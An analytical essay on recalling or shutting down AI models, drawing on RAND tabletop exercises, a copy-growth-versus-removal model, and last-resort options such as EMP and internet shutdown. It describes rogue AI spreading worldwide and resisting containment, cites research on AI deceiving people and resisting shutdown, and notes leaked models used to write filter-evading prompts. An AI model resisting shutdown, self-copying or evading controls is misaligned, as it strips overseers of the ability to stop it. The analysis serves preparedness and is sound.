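A developer that has a control channel may still be reluctant to use it. Cruise could have parked its cars the morning after its 2023 crash but didn't. O'Brien and colleagues expect AI developers to worry about lost revenue, damaged reputations and lawsuits from customers. They suggest contracts that reserve the right to withdraw a model, and a fund in which companies pool their losses, as shipowners do.

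The Andon cord lets any worker on a Toyota production line pause it. If several people can similarly each stop a model, one reluctant executive is less able to block a necessary stop. Unnecessary stops also become more likely, because any one of those people could be mistaken.

Governments can be reluctant too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, part of the research organisation RAND, developed them with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet facing a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional model, FlowGPT. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset.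 The officials also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on the developer's account.

Customers tend to depend more on a model the longer they use it, so the fastest withdrawals are a poor guide to withdrawing a model that has been in use for longer. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many customers had built anything on them. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days. For critical customers, O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

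Stopping one model may also send its users to another. If a share s of the harmful use moves to a rival model, where it does d times as much harm as before, then:

reduction in harm = 1 − s × d

Suppose 80% of the harmful use moves to a rival model and the rest stops. If the rival is half as useful to criminals, harm falls by 60%. If it is equally useful, harm falls by only 20%. In the second half of the European exercises, an open-weight model appeared that was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safeguards. The officials' leverage over FlowGPT's developer then helped little.

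An open model can even force a developer to withdraw a hosted one. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, people use a leaked model to write prompts that get past a stronger hosted model's filters. The hosted model's developer can't improve the filters fast enough, so it withdraws the model, but it can't withdraw the leaked one.

The optimistic argument is therefore defensible only in a narrower form, that a developer can cut off access to a hosted model within hours if it knows the model is dangerous and accepts the consequences of stopping it. This also assumes that the model doesn't interfere, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites research in which AI systems deceived people or resisted shutdown.

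### The argument that nobody can recall a released model

The pessimistic argument is just as short:

1. No recall reaches every unit.
2. Anyone with a surviving copy of a model can make more copies.
3. Therefore, nobody can recall a released model.

The claim about recalls is too strong, since Fiat Chrysler completed one small recall and Waymo reports that its updates reached every affected car. But it fairly describes large recalls of products that customers hold. Similarly, copies of LLaMA and WizardLM-2 survived their developers' attempts to remove them.

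If recalling a model means eliminating every copy, the conclusion is probably right. But a car recall that fixes two thirds of the cars still prevents injuries, and a partial recall of a model might also help. That depends on how quickly people replace the copies that others remove and how much harm the remaining copies can do.

### Copying against removal

Suppose that each running copy of a model leads, on average, to g new copies a week, while hosting companies and the authorities remove a fraction r of the copies. If N(t) is the number of copies after t weeks, then:

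N(t) = N(0) × (1 + g − r)^t

The number of copies falls only if r is greater than g. For cars, g is zero because a faulty car doesn't produce more faulty cars, so any steady rate of repair will eventually clear almost the whole fleet. The table gives invented examples that start with 1,000 units.

| Units | Weekly growth, g | Weekly removal, r | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0% | 5% | 69 |
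| Model copies | 10% | 5% | 12,643 |
| Model copies | 10% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Model copies | 10% | 15% | 69 |

Removing 5% of the cars each week eliminates nearly all of them, but if the authorities remove model copies at the same rate, the number of copies still grows more than twelvefold. To match the result for cars, they would have to remove copies three times as fast.

Unlike cars missed by a recall, AI copies missed by a sweep can multiply, so a single sweep has only a temporary effect. If it removes 99% of 1,000 copies and nobody removes any more, the remaining 10 grow back to 1,000 in about 48 weeks at 10% a week, or in less than seven days if they double every day.

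Removal also tends to slow as the easy units run out. In Tesla's Autopilot recall, the share of the remaining cars fixed per quarter fell from 57% to 7%. Suppose a model's weekly removal rate starts at 30% and falls by a tenth of its current value each week, while g stays at 10%. The number of copies falls from 1,000 to about 360 after 11 weeks, then rises and passes 1,000 again 30 weeks after the start, so an official who looked only at the first two months would wrongly think the campaign was working.

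Replacement kept pace with removal in practice for Mozi, a malicious program. But Mozi spreads by itself, whereas a model usually spreads only when people copy it. Nobody has measured g or r for any open-weight model, and the true rates could be far from those in the table.

### A copy needs hardware to run on

The formula allows endless growth, but running copies of a large model need expensive chips. Suppose there is only enough available hardware for K copies, and growth slows in proportion as that hardware fills up. If r is less than g, the number of running copies settles at:

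K × (1 − r/g)

With hardware for 5,000 copies and growth of 10% a week, removing 5% a week leaves 2,500 running, and removing 8% leaves 1,000. In this version, removal too slow to eliminate the model still greatly reduces its use. Authorities could also lower K, the number of copies the hardware can run, by restricting access to the chips.

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their main framework because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable for them. But in an appendix they argue that cloud companies could help. Most large-scale AI use runs on these companies' machines, because big models need a lot of memory and cloud computing is usually cheaper. The companies could keep an emergency phone line to the police and help trace harmful use to a customer. They could also check the identity of new customers who rent large numbers of chips, such as more than 1,000 for three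 months.

That example threshold would miss a lot of use today. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights fit on 19 chips, so a customer could run about 50 copies on fewer than 1,000 chips. A lower threshold would catch more of this use but would also require checks on many more ordinary businesses.

The benefit of partly reducing the number of running copies depends on the type of harm. If criminals use a model to send fraudulent messages, halving the number of copies might roughly halve the damage. For a catastrophe that needs to happen only once, the benefit depends on how many such events were expected before the reduction. Cutting the expected number from 2 to 0.2 lowers the chance of at least one from 86% to 18%. Cutting it from 20 to 2, also a 90% reduction, lowers the chance only from near certainty to 86%.

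Counting copies is even less useful when someone needs only one copy for an afternoon, for example to plan an attack. Removing 90% of all copies would not stop that person if they still had one. The pessimistic argument is strongest for harms like this.

### Containing an AI and getting rid of it

People can also store a model without running it. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating and spreading, from eliminating the threat. In the copying model, cutting a network connection lowers g, but somebody still has to find and delete the copies. If people restore the connection too early, dormant copies can start running and spreading again.

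Gruetzemacher identifies five things an uncontrolled AI would need in order to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. Removing them would also hurt people. The framework recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading, for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene. It recommends planned escalation against an AI that works to defeat each countermeasure, and the last step could be cutting off electricity. Preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power would make such measures less deadly, and officials might then be more willing to use them.

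The framework leaves out detection and verification. It can help officials choose a response once they know what is happening, but it offers no reason to think they would find out in time.

### Three last resorts

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against an AI that had spread across the world's computers and threatened humanity. For each of three options, Vermeer lists the assumptions it depends on and assesses how plausible they are.

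The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. The strongest pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, but a metal-clad building without windows would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. Each explosion would produce a near-maximum pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack and retaliate. The pulses could also destroy power grids people need while leaving some of the AI's shielded machines intact.

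Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still very harmful. Vermeer considers three ways to do it. One is for the United States to try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but it would need control of nearly all of them, and most are probably based abroad. Another is to target the internet's address book, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its 13 main servers have their headquarters in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

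The third way is to disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest of these buildings and some important undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but enough other routes would remain for a determined AI to keep communicating. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

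The last option is to use other AI programs against the AI. Some could spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needs. Others could find its copies and delete them. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative, since a program free enough to defeat a powerful AI might itself escape human control. Its advantage would be that its makers could give it whole data centres, while the opposing AI would have to find computing power on hacked devices. Mozi survived a kill switch that was a much simpler version of this idea.

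Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that most cybersecurity professionals see AI defences as the only solution to the misuse of open-weight models. Misuse is a different problem from an AI acting on its own, and a defence can block attacks without finding or deleting the attacker's copy of the model.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. He deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that requires lengthy negotiations with other countries. His pessimism about three extreme options therefore doesn't show that ordinary ones would fail. His conclusion also depends heavily on how clever he assumes the AI to be. If it can get around every obstacle, no countermeasure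 will look good, and no real case exists to test that assumption.

### Fifty people in a simulated crisis

Vermeer also co-wrote *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the report on RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. RAND ran the exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, each time with different players in the roles of the president's most senior security advisers.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computers worldwide and started taking over factories.

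Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between runs, from one official among 12 players in the third run to all 11 players in the fourth. Conclusions that came up in all four runs are therefore more informative than those from one or two.

In every run, players doubted that the government could shut down computer-controlled machinery on a large scale. They wanted to be able to shut down particular systems, with the help of the companies that made and operated them. Some thought shutdown switches might have to be physically built into the machines, because an attacker who controlled the software could block a remote command. Players in one run said the AI might also have compromised the phone and computer networks they needed to organise a response.

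The players also couldn't choose a response until they knew who was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China was responsible, but wanted China's help with containment if the attacker was an uncontrolled AI. They did find some measures that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

The maker of a faulty car is seldom in doubt, but detecting a problem with AI may have to include finding out which model is responsible, who is running it and whether anyone is directing it. A developer could withdraw its model within minutes and still not stop an attack if the attacker was using a different one.

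Smith and colleagues report that many players thought an effective response to the AI might be nearly impossible. The players reached that conclusion partly because the designers had decided that the AI would spread worldwide before the players knew what it was. The exercise doesn't show that a real AI could spread so far unnoticed. The players also discussed shutdowns without attempting any, and RAND hadn't yet tested whether the tools the players asked for would have helped.

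More sessions can't fully solve this. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. These four account for about 100 of those hours. That many sessions can show fairly reliably what worries experienced people and what they disagree about, but not how often a shutdown would work, because the designers or the facilitator decide what happens next.

The exercises are better at finding gaps in plans, and a recurring gap is the lack of clear thresholds for an emergency response. The European officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because they had no agreed threshold for one. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in companies' safety frameworks. The researchers warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control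 of enough resources before anyone detects it, and recommend that developers practise their procedures regularly.

Some developers already hold exercises. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios. But Curi reports that AI companies' plans for the aftermath of a catastrophe focus mainly on educating members of Congress, which would do little to speed up a shutdown. To measure how long it takes to carry out a shutdown, a developer would have to cut off a group of real customers who had agreed to the test, ideally without warning the engineers on duty.
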